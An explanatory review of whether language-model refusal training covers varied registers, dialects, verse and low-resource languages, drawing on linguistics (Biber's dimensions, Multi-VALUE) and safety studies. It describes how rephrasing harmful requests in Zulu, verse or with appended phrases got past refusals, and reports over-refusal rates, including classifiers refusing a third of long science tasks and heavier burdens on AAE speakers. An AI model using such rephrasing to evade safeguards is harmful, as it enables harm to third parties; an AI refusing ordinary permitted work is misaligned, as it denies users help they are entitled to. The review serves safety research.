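# Does refusal training cover the full range of registers and dialects?

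## Refusal training, register and dialect

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud or with building a weapon. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text across a very large collection of documents, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes refusal training. Refusal training uses examples of requests that the developers consider harmful, together with refusals or with scores that reward refusing. However many examples there are, they are only a sample of the ways in which someone might phrase a harmful request, and the sample is skewed towards English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports that safety benchmarks, adversarial testing and protective filters rest mainly on English-language data that reflect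 Western norms. English itself varies widely, since people write it as lawyers and as teenagers, in dialects such as Nigerian English and African American English (AAE), and in text messages and occasionally verse.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to produce similar responses. For a harmful request, the wanted response is usually a refusal. The data also need harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. Subtler imbalances matter too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which extends safety training to many languages, notes that without further examples mixed in, its safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on such data might learn to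 refuse short requests, whatever they ask for.

In preference training, developers take two responses to the same request, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make that one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common algorithm for this. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the model itself generates the responses. It produces three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus a refusal elicited by a special instruction.

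In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a separate model trained on human preferences, or a safety classifier, which labels text as harmful or harmless. A model can learn to score well without becoming safer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes one such classifier, therefore uses two other models to check the results of its safety training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a variant in which the reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for whatever help the model can safely offer. This training should depend less on recognising harmful requests by their wording, though developers still train on only a sample of possible prompts.

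Later stages of training can undo some of the safety gained in earlier ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. On the SORRY-Bench test, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. For the instruction-following version, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference training, and fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate for the same version fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. The checkpoints differ in training data as well as in method, so the figures do not isolate the effect of each method. They do suggest that the large drop in this model came with the supervised examples, and that the make-up of those examples therefore matters a good deal.

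Many developers also place safety classifiers around the model, which can block a request before the model answers or stop a response before it reaches the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that have identical weights and differ only in these safeguards. Classifiers also make mistakes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long multi-step tasks in one test, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passing them to another model. Someone testing a commercial product from outside may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier refused.

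### Register, dialect, style and language

Linguists have separate terms for the ways two texts can differ while asking for the same thing. *Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation, news reporting or academic prose. The situation shapes the linguistic features. For example, people in conversation address each other, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. Few registers have unique features. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, but at different frequencies, so linguists can place texts on numerical scales of register, of which Biber's dimensions are the best known.

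A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, who may share a region, class or ethnicity. Everyone switches between registers throughout the day, but many people keep the same dialect. Style is how someone chooses to speak or write within a register. Biber and Conrad use the word only for aesthetic preferences, such as those of a particular novelist, but studies of refusal need a broader sense that includes verse, slang and an angry tone. The largest differences in this range are between separate languages.

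A harmless request in everyday English might read, "My bread keeps going stale. How can I keep it fresh?" Here are four other ways to write it.

| What changes | The request |
|---|---|
| Register (a formal letter) | "The undersigned seeks advice on the prevention of staling in household bread." |
| Dialect (AAE) | "My bread be going stale. How can I keep it fresh?" |
| Style (verse) | "My loaf turns stale before the week is through. To keep it fresh, what is a cook to do?" |
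| Language (French) | "Mon pain rassit toujours trop vite. Comment puis-je le garder frais ?" |

All four writers want the same advice about bread. The letter turns verbs into nouns and drops both "I" and the question. In the AAE version, "be" marks something that happens regularly, which standard English expresses in other ways. The verse keeps standard grammar and adds metre and rhyme.

Real texts mix these categories, since speakers of every dialect write formal letters and slang depends partly on the speaker's group and partly on mood. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, found that much of the computational research treats "register", "genre" and "text type" as interchangeable and picks its categories for convenience. A study's description of what the researchers changed in the text is therefore more informative than its label.

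### Meaning or familiar form

Suppose that every harmful request in a model's safety data is in plain written English. At least two rules would fit that data equally well: refuse requests for certain kinds of harm, or refuse them only when they are worded like the examples. Training on the examples cannot separate these rules, because both lead to the same response to every example. They differ only when someone asks for the same harm in an unfamiliar form. A model could also learn something in between, with refusal weakening as the wording moves away from the training examples.

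*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) supplied the standard term, "mismatched generalisation", for refusal that depends on the form of a request. It argues that pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model picks up abilities that its safety data doesn't cover. A harmful request gets through when the model can understand it and act on it, but it lies outside what the safety training covered. If the model cannot understand the request, the result is confusion, which is a different failure.

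Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to be safe. They built jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on both principles and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts drawn from the developers' own safety testing and on over 96% of the prompts overall. Those models are now several generations old and the figures are out of date, but the paper's argument about scale has held up better. It holds that making models larger would not close the gap and might widen it, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover them all.

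Two limits on this evidence bear on dialect and register. The team could not inspect the companies' safety data, so mismatched generalisation was a plausible explanation of their results that they did not observe directly. Their central example was also an artificial encoding of text that nobody uses in conversation. AAE and legal prose are much closer to the English of the safety data, and pretraining text contains plenty of both, so refusal might well generalise to them even if it does not generalise to encoded text.

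### The finding on low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) was an early test of refusal on natural languages. It machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages, including low-resource ones, which have little digital text available for training, and had people label the replies. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. No high- or medium-resource language reached 15%. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because the model identified or translated the text instead of responding to it, so the lower figures for those languages do not mean that refusal worked better. GPT-4 knew Zulu well enough to answer the instructions, but not well enough to refuse them reliably.

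The gap has persisted in smaller open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused few harmless requests in any group. Size seems to help. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model kept strong safety behaviour across twelve European languages, while smaller models struggled.

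Aziz and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to find out what goes wrong. For each high-resource language, they subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They pooled these differences across languages to get a single direction in the model's internal space, and used a prompt's position along it as a harmfulness score. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing, so refusal depends on it. In low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, usually well. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages, and fewer reached the range at which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction to the model's activity restored many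 refusals, though some harmful prompts still got through.

This complicates the question of whether refusal depends on a request's meaning or its form. A model can have usable information about what a request means, yet whether it refuses can still depend on how familiar the request looks, because the link between that information and refusal is tuned to familiar text. The same may be true of English dialects, but this hasn't been measured.

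### Two kinds of error, and who bears them

A model can fail by answering a harmful request (harmful compliance) or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Both rates matter, because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. Anthropic publishes both for Claude Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site, the harmless rate rose to 99.53% and over-refusal to 0.34%. These figures pool seven languages, all in the high or middle groups of Aziz and colleagues. A pooled average can be high even when the model does much worse in one variety of language.

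Harmful compliance first hurts whoever the user means to harm, but it can also hurt users who mean no harm. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model working in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. People who don't normally use a language or style can also exploit a model's weakness in it, because anyone can write in Zulu with a translation tool or ask for a rhyme.

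Over-refusal harms the person who asked, and if it depends on how a question is worded, it harms some groups more than others. A poet can easily rephrase a question in prose, but a speaker of AAE would have to give up an ordinary way of writing to get the answer that others get at once. Filters that mistake a dialect for abuse place the same unequal burden on its speakers.

### Attack success rate

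Studies usually report harmful compliance as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged harmful. They use this term even when the "attack" is an ordinary question in another dialect. Some developers instead report the complement, which *Olmo 3* (2025) calls refusal accuracy.

Results depend heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success, even if it was vague or mistaken. Anthropic also grades conservatively, counting as harmful some replies that declined the explicit request and discouraged the behaviour but then gave procedural detail.

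Human labelling is slow, so studies often use a judge model, a language model that reads each response and labels it. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 23 of the 43 studies they reviewed used one, and warned that judges miss subtle harm and that adversarial prompts can mislead the judge as well as the model under test. Aziz and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels on 600 examples and found 92.5% agreement, though the judge tended to label responses as refusals when they were not.

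Even a good judge can distort a low rate. Let *p* be the true ASR, *s* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. Then

measured ASR = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

With invented but reasonable values of *p* = 5%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, the measured rate is about 9%, nearly double the true rate. If the judge misreads verse more often and *f* rises to 10%, the measured rate for verse is 14%, even though the model's behavior has not changed. Differences in the judge's error rates can therefore distort a comparison between two varieties of English.

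The number of attempts matters at least as much. ASR@10 counts a request as answered if any of ten attempts produces a harmful response. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the model instead always answers the same 5% of requests and no others, the rate after ten attempts is still 5%. Real models fall somewhere between, depending on how much their failures depend on the particular request rather than on chance and wording.

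Yong and colleagues provide a rough illustration by trying each request in four low-resource languages. Attempts in Zulu succeeded on 53% of requests, and 79% of requests succeeded in at least one of the four languages. If the four results had been independent, the combined figure would have been 84%, close to the observed rate, so a refusal in one language was weak evidence that the same request would be refused in another.

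## Measuring variation with Biber's dimensions

Safety examples in a dataset are easier to count by language, such as Zulu or English, than by register within English, because many requests are partly formal and partly conversational. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, usually measure differences in register with the dimensions Douglas Biber introduced in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988).

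### From feature counts to dimensions

Biber started with texts from 23 registers. The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* lists about 500 written texts in 15 genres from the LOB Corpus of British English, 87 spoken texts from the London-Lund Corpus, and some personal and professional letters. In each text Biber counted 67 features. Some are word classes, such as nouns and prepositions, and others are constructions, such as passives and relative clauses. A few are lists of words with related meanings, such as "private verbs", which are verbs of thought and feeling like "think", "know" and "hope". Lancaster University's *Conversation and speech in American English*, a textbook guide to the method, gives a word list or an example for nearly every feature. It converts most counts to rates per 1,000 words so that long and short texts can be compared.

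The next step is factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding groups of features that vary together. Texts with many contractions, for example, tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns. Factor analysis accounts for such correlations with a small number of underlying factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which measures the strength and direction of their relationship. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints Biber's loadings. Past-tense verbs load at 0.90 on the second factor, a strong positive relationship. Nouns load at −0.80 on the first, so they become rarer as contractions and pronouns become more common.

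The factors still need interpreting. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from Biber's book, states the assumption behind this step, which is that features that often occur together share a communicative function. Contractions and the word "you" have little in common grammatically, but both suit people talking to each other without time to plan. Biber called an interpreted factor a dimension. The dimensions' names therefore reflect his interpretation of the statistics, although Argamon notes that analyses of other corpora have supported the factors' generality.

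Most work uses six dimensions. A seventh is based only on the verbs "seem" and "appear". The sentences in this table are invented, and each contains some of the features that count towards its end of the scale.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: "I think it's late, don't you?" | Informational: "The report covers recent changes in regional rail traffic." |
| 2 | Narrative: "She had missed the train, so she walked home." | Non-narrative: "The train leaves at nine and stops twice." |
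| 3 | Explicit reference: "Passengers who need assistance and information should ask staff." | Situation-dependent reference: "Put it over there now." |
| 4 | Overt persuasion: "You should book early if you want to get a seat." | No overt persuasion: "The train has eight coaches." |
| 5 | Abstract: "The line was therefore closed by the operator." | Non-abstract: "The operator shut the line." |
| 6 | On-line elaboration: "I'm sure that this train is the one that he takes." | Integrated information: "His usual train leaves at nine." |

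"On-line" here refers to speech that people produce in real time, adding information clause by clause. A text has a score on every dimension, so a message to a friend about a missed train could be both involved and narrative. Studies do not always label the scales the same way. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reverse the labels on the two ends of Dimension 3, so it is safer to check which features count as positive than to rely on the labels.

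### Scoring a text

The University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* sets out the calculation. Let *f* be a feature's rate in the text, *m* its average rate in the reference corpus, and *s* its standard deviation there, which measures how much the rate typically varies between texts. The standardised rate is

*z* = (*f* − *m*) / *s*,

and the dimension score is

*D* = (sum of *z* for features that load positively) − (sum of *z* for features that load negatively).

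Standardising gives each feature equal weight. Without it, nouns would dominate the sum because they are so common. In this formula, the loadings determine which features are included and whether each is added or subtracted, but not how much each one counts.

Here are two invented requests of 20 words each. The casual one reads, "I think my tomato plant's dying and I don't know why. Can you tell me what it needs this week?" The formal one reads, "Please provide a list of the causes of leaf loss in tomato plants in pots, with remedies for each cause." A full Dimension 1 score uses 28 features, but this example uses five, with invented reference figures. Rates are per 1,000 words, with standardised rates in brackets.

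| Feature | Sign | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Casual request | Formal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | + | 20 | 10 | 100 (+8.0) | 0 (−2.0) |
| Contractions | + | 20 | 20 | 100 (+4.0) | 0 (−1.0) |
| Second-person pronouns | + | 10 | 20 | 50 (+2.0) | 0 (−0.5) |
| Nouns | − | 180 | 30 | 150 (−1.0) | 450 (+9.0) |
| Prepositions | − | 100 | 25 | 0 (−4.0) | 300 (+8.0) |

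The casual request scores 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 19, because subtracting a negative number adds to the total. The formal request scores −2 − 1 − 0.5 − 9 − 8 = −20.5. The method correctly puts the two requests at opposite ends of the scale, although both writers want to save a tomato plant.

### Why short prompts are a problem

The individual figures in that table are absurd, however, because one word can greatly change the rates in such short texts. A noun rate nine standard deviations above average would be extraordinary in a long text, but here it comes from a short sentence with nine nouns. If the casual writer had typed "do not" instead of "don't", which few readers would notice, the score would have fallen from 19 to 16.

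The rate of private verbs can be measured only coarsely in a short prompt. In 20 words, none gives a standardised rate of −2, one gives +3 and two give +8. If each word independently had a 2% chance of being a private verb, which matches the invented average of 20 per 1,000, about two thirds of 20-word prompts would contain none. Chance alone would typically move the standardised rate by about three standard deviations, compared with 0.7 in a text of 400 words. Nieth and colleagues treat about 400 words as the minimum for stable measurements, and many requests to a chatbot are far shorter.

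Short texts also bias Dimension 1 scores downward. One of the features that lower the score is the type/token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to be high in short texts because writers have had little chance to repeat themselves. The casual request has a ratio of 95% and the formal one 90%, much higher than either writer could keep up for several pages. If an analyst compared such prompts with long documents, this feature would make the prompts look more informational than they are.

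Linguists who study social media have faced the same problem. Clarke and Grieve (2017), in *Dimensions of Abusive Language on Twitter*, analysed racist and sexist tweets, which typically had fewer than 30 words. They recorded only whether each feature occurred in a tweet, then looked for features that tended to occur together, and found three dimensions of variation within the collection. *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of English Tweets* applies the same approach to tweets more generally, using multiple correspondence analysis, a technique similar to factor analysis that works on yes-or-no data.

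This version suits prompts better, but it produces new dimensions for each collection, so the results are not scores on Biber's scales. Longer prompts also have more chances to contain any given feature, so analysts need to control for length. Analysts can instead join many prompts and score the whole batch. That gives a stable average for a dataset but hides the variation among prompts. A dataset split evenly between slang and legal prose could have the same average as one of only ordinary news English.

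Even long texts vary internally. Milička and colleagues divided human-written texts in two and found that the second parts scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, a shift towards informational writing. A small difference between safety data and another collection could therefore come only from which part of each text the researchers sampled.

### Verse, older English and dialect

The reference corpus limits what the scores mean. LOB samples prose published in the United Kingdom in 1961, so the written part of the 1988 analysis had no verse, archaic English or chatbot prompts. A sonnet's score only describes how its grammar compares with that of conversation, letters and published prose. None of the features measures rhyme or metre. Argamon points out that they mostly concern local word choice and grammar, which also leaves out a text's overall structure.

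Programs that count Biber's features can also miss older English forms. Lancaster University lists the second-person pronouns as "you", "your", "yours", "yourself" and "yourselves". A program using that list would find none in "Dost thou know why thy bread grows stale?", although the question is addressed directly to someone, and would therefore underestimate how involved the sentence is. Measuring how far a poem is from the safety data requires other measurements alongside Biber's.

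The dimensions also do not measure dialect. Gracheva (2023) tested whether social groups differ in the variation that Biber's approach measures. Register explained much of this variation, but the writers' age and gender did not help explain it. Within each register, people of the same age group or gender still varied extensively. This supports treating register as separate from social identity, though age and gender are not dialects, and a comparison of speakers of different dialects might give a different result.

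Dialect can distort a register score. AAE speakers can leave out "be" in some sentences, such as "She tall." On Dimension 1, "be" as a main verb counts as a sign of involvement. Two friends chatting in AAE may therefore score as slightly less involved than two friends having the same chat in standard English, because the feature list assumes standard grammar. Researchers who compare dialects on Biber's scales risk mistaking differences in grammar for differences in formality.

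### Feature inventories and Multi-VALUE

For dialect, linguists use inventories of grammatical features. The largest for English is the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE). *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the work of 87 linguists drawing on 175 publications. It covers 235 features, such as a present tense without "-s" ("He speak English"), in 75 varieties. For each variety, the atlas records whether a feature is pervasive or obligatory, moderately common, rare or absent, or notes that there is no information. A dialect is described by its ratings on many features, and few features belong to only one dialect.

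An inventory describes a dialect but does not supply requests written in it. Ziems and colleagues built a program, Multi-VALUE, that rewrites standard American English using 189 of the features and covers 50 dialects. They left out creoles, which have their own vocabularies and are hard for other English speakers to follow. The program works in three steps:

1. It analyses the grammar of a sentence, labelling subjects, verbs and so on.
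2. It searches for places where one of the dialect's features could apply.
3. It makes the change with a probability based on eWAVE's rating: 100% for obligatory features, 60% for those in the middle, 30% for rare ones, and zero for features that are absent or undocumented.

One rule for Colloquial Singapore English turns "The bread was eaten by the dog" into "The bread give the dog eat." To do this, the program finds the passive verb and the noun for whoever performs the action, then rearranges the sentence. Other rules only add or remove an ending. The rules are meant to change grammar while preserving meaning, so a rewritten request should be as harmful or harmless as the original. Researchers can then compare a model's responses to both versions and, if the rewriting is accurate, attribute any difference to the grammar.

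To check that, Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to mark mistakes in about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules for which they report accuracy, 74 were over 95% accurate and only two were below 85%. Whole sentences were less accurate, because a single wrong change makes the sentence wrong. Chicano English speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in one test set, and Indian English speakers accepted 66.1%. The program makes more changes for Indian English, so each sentence has more chances to contain an error. If each change has an independent 95% chance of being right, a sentence with eight changes has a 66% chance of being entirely right.

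The checking was also uneven across dialects, since 29 of the 72 speakers spoke Chicano English but only one spoke urban African American English (AAE). This gives little support to the AAE rules, which matter most for refusal studies in the United States.

Rewritten sentences also differ from what speakers write, because the program keeps the original vocabulary, topic and spelling and adds dialect features with the same probabilities in every situation. Speakers use more dialect features with friends than in a job application, which Ziems and colleagues acknowledge by letting users adjust the density of features. If a model fails on rewritten requests, that is good evidence that grammar affects it. Success is weaker evidence that the model treats the dialect's speakers fairly, because their vocabulary and spelling might still cause problems.

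### Defining coverage

To judge how well a set of safety data covers the variation in English, researchers need to compare its register and dialect measurements with those of a second collection. In a 1993 article, excerpted in Lancaster University's *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Biber judged how representative a sample is by how much of the population's variation it captures, in both text types and linguistic features. He argued that defining the population matters more than sample size, and that without a definition nobody can judge whether a sample is representative. Adding another million examples of the same kind of request would not make safety data more varied.

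A practical sample also needs a sampling frame, an itemised list from which to draw texts. For books, the compilers of LOB used a national bibliography. The compilers of Brown, its American counterpart, used the holdings of a university library and a private library in Providence, Rhode Island. Biber considered these holdings less representative of everything in print. Safety researchers who use a public collection of chatbot conversations face a similar problem, since the people who contributed may differ from chatbot users in general.

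Suppose that researchers have chosen a population and sorted its texts into kinds, using dimension scores for register and feature inventories for dialect. A simple measure of coverage is the overlap between the two distributions. Let *p*ₖ be the share of the safety data that belongs to kind *k*, and *q*ₖ the share of the reference population. Then

coverage = sum over all kinds of the smaller of *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ.

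The result is 100% if the two distributions match exactly and 0% if they have nothing in common. The figures in the next table are invented for illustration, and for simplicity each text belongs to exactly one kind.

| Kind of English | Safety data | Users' prompts | Language at large | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written English | 90% | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Formal prose | 6% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
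| Conversational English | 3% | 25% | 53% | 0% |
| AAE | 1% | 4.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Verse | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| **Coverage by the safety data** | | **70%** | **35%** | **0%** |

In this hypothetical example, the same safety data cover 70% of users' prompts (60 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0), 35% of the language at large, and none of the prompts from an attacker who has found that verse works best. Coverage is lower for the language at large mainly because people are much more conversational when they talk than when they write to the chatbot. Coverage of the attacker's prompts is zero because they are all verse and the dataset contains none.

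Each reference population has its own problems. Users' prompts are the natural choice for a product, but harmful requests are a small part of them and may differ in style from the rest. Some speakers may also have learned to avoid their dialect when typing to a chatbot, in which case the chatbot's logs would understate demand for that dialect. The language at large has no agreed boundaries. Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992) distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. A popular newspaper makes up a large part of what people read, though few of its readers write that way. Production is the better basis for anticipating what people will type, but it is much harder to sample.

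The overlap formula has its own weakness, because it gives higher scores to safety data whose proportions match those of users' prompts. Suppose a developer replaced the safety data in the table with equal shares of all five kinds. Coverage of users' prompts would fall from 70% to 55%, even though a dataset of 10,000 examples would contain 2,000 in AAE instead of 100. Biber's account supports the equal shares, because it recommends stratified sampling. In this method, researchers identify the groups in advance and sample from every one, so that the inclusion of small groups does not depend on luck. For refusal training, the number of examples of each kind may matter more than its share, so coverage figures are most useful alongside these counts.

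Sorting texts into kinds also involves arbitrary boundaries. Nieth and colleagues avoid them by comparing all 67 feature rates at once. They use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a function that gives two texts a high similarity if their feature rates are close and a low one if they are far apart. Applied to safety data and a reference population, the squared distance would be

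MMD² = average similarity within the safety data + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the two collections have the same distribution, texts are as similar across collections as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how close to zero to expect, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples of 600 human-written texts from the same register. The squared distance rarely exceeded about 0.0025. In every register, all seven language models they tested wrote text that was further than this from human writing. The team suggests applying the measure to the data used for instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests. It could also be applied to safety data, but it would need longer texts than most prompts, and a single distance is not enough to identify which kind of English is missing.

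### Average and worst-case coverage

Coverage describes the data, and a model may still refuse reliably in kinds of English that its safety data lack. To connect the two, researchers need to test the model on each kind. Let *a*ₖ be the attack success rate for kind *k*. Then

average ASR = sum over all kinds of *q*ₖ × *a*ₖ,

worst-case ASR = the largest *a*ₖ.

Suppose the rates are 2% for plain written English, 3% for formal prose, 4% for conversational English, 6% for AAE and 40% for verse. The average, weighted by the users' prompts in the table, is about 3%. Halving the rate for verse would lower that average by only a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed. But the average is irrelevant to an attacker who knows about the weakness, because they can send every request in verse and get the 40% rate.

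Ordinary users write as they usually do rather than searching for the form of English that a model handles worst, so what matters to them is how well the model works on average for people who write like them. An average over all users can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose that a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests in plain or formal English, 2% in conversational English, 5% in verse and 10% in AAE, and that the overall rate is about 1.7%. People who write in AAE then face a rate roughly six times the overall one. Publishing the rate for each group would reveal the problem, as would testing on a sample in which every group is large enough to measure.

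Nobody has a list of all the forms an attacker could try, so the highest rate in a set of tests is only a lower bound on the true worst case. An untested form could have a higher rate. The search is limited to forms that the model understands, because attacks work only in those, but capable models understand a great many. The weakest form may not be the one with the fewest safety examples, because refusal could generalise well to some unfamiliar kinds of English and badly to others. Developers can use coverage to decide where to test first, but they still have to run the tests.

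## Counting what training and test data contain

The coverage formulas require counts of each kind of English, and researchers have made some of these counts. The most complete are for pretraining text, because several large collections of it are public. Few developers publish their safety data, so researchers have relied more on public test sets.

### Registers in pretraining data

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web text by register. They used HPLT v2, a very large web collection with register labels from an automatic classifier. The table gives the size of each main register in billions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

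| Register | Typical texts | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Translated pages of any kind | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, guides | 100 |
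| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Songs and poems make up about 0.7% of the total, and speech about 1.1%. The songs and poems still come to 20 billion tokens, which is roughly 15 billion words, or 150,000 long novels. A model can learn a great deal about verse from that much text, so mismatched generalisation is possible if its safety data contain little or no verse.

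Myntti and colleagues then trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens, and tested them on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. No model trained on just one of the nine main registers did as well as a model trained on a random sample of the whole collection. Each register also had its own strengths. Models trained on how-to text did well on physical reasoning but scored barely above chance on world knowledge, while narrative text helped with questions about social situations but did little for science.

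The best mixtures, which combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, beat the unsorted collection. Adding forums and speech lowered the average score. A developer who chose pretraining data by these scores would cut much of the conversational English, even though none of the nine benchmarks measures how well a model handles conversation. The benchmarks put poetry at the same disadvantage, as Myntti and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test refusal, but their results suggest that what a small model learns from one register carries over only partly to tasks that suit another. The same could be true of refusal.

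### AAE and the filters that remove it

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated the amount of AAE in twelve public pretraining collections. They ran a dialect classifier that other researchers had built from tweets and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely label. The share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its successor, RedPajama-v2. It was lower still, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text that the team used as a baseline.

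A tiny share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. Dolma, the collection behind the first Olmo models, has about 3.1 million documents labeled as African American English (AAE), or 0.12% of the total. A safety dataset of 10,000 requests with the same share would have only 12 such requests.

The classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4, another widely used collection. They found recognisable AAE features in 45% of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The published shares therefore probably include too many of the documents the classifier picked out, though it also missed documents with a little AAE in mostly mainstream English.

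Much of the text that did contain AAE features was unlike everyday speech. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as AAE shared runs of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-generated, and others came from forum users or companies imitating AAE on social media. A model may therefore have seen a fair amount of AAE as performance but very little in the register that someone would use to ask for help.

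Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers usually filter web text to remove other languages, offensive material and low-quality pages. Deas and colleagues tried 16 automatic filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. C4's developers used a cruder method, a list of banned words. The list reduced the number of AAE documents in C4 from about 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37%, compared with about 8% of all documents. Sentences without "be", such as "he running", were the most common AAE feature before this filtering and much less common afterwards.

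Better filters alone would not solve the problem. Most of the 16 participants preferred transcripts of African American English conversation to lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these counts for the leading commercial models. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, prepared for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes the text as a large multilingual mixture of more than 10 trillion tokens. That description is too general for anyone to estimate the share of any dialect.

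### Repeated sentence patterns in post-training data

A dataset can cover many topics and still use the same few kinds of sentence. One way to detect this is to replace each word with its part of speech and look for recurring sequences, called syntactic templates. "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Rome founded?" both have the template adverb, verb, name, verb.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to associate sentence templates with subjects. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on about 21,600 examples, in which each type of fact always had the same template. The largest version then scored 0.94 out of 1 on facts in their usual template and 0.40 on facts in a template from another subject. Its answers depended more on the template than on the meaning, as it still scored 0.93 in the usual template when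 the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer.

The researchers built that dataset to create the association, and their evidence from real refusal data is much weaker. In a subset of WildJailbreak, a public collection of safety training examples, they found one template for politely asking for guidance 87 times. The subset has about 50,000 examples, so this template accounts for less than 0.2% of them. That is a sign of repetition, but it is far from enough to show that a few patterns dominate.

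They also attached phrases from other parts of the training data to 1,000 harmful requests. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused 40% of the original requests. Adding a phrase from reasoning exercises, which never included refusals, cut the rate to as little as 2.5%. But phrases from mathematics data raised it in eight of ten conditions, to as much as 79%. If the model had simply learned to associate refusal with the templates of its safety data, both kinds of phrase should have lowered the rate. An added phrase also changes the task the model seems to be given, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of grammar.

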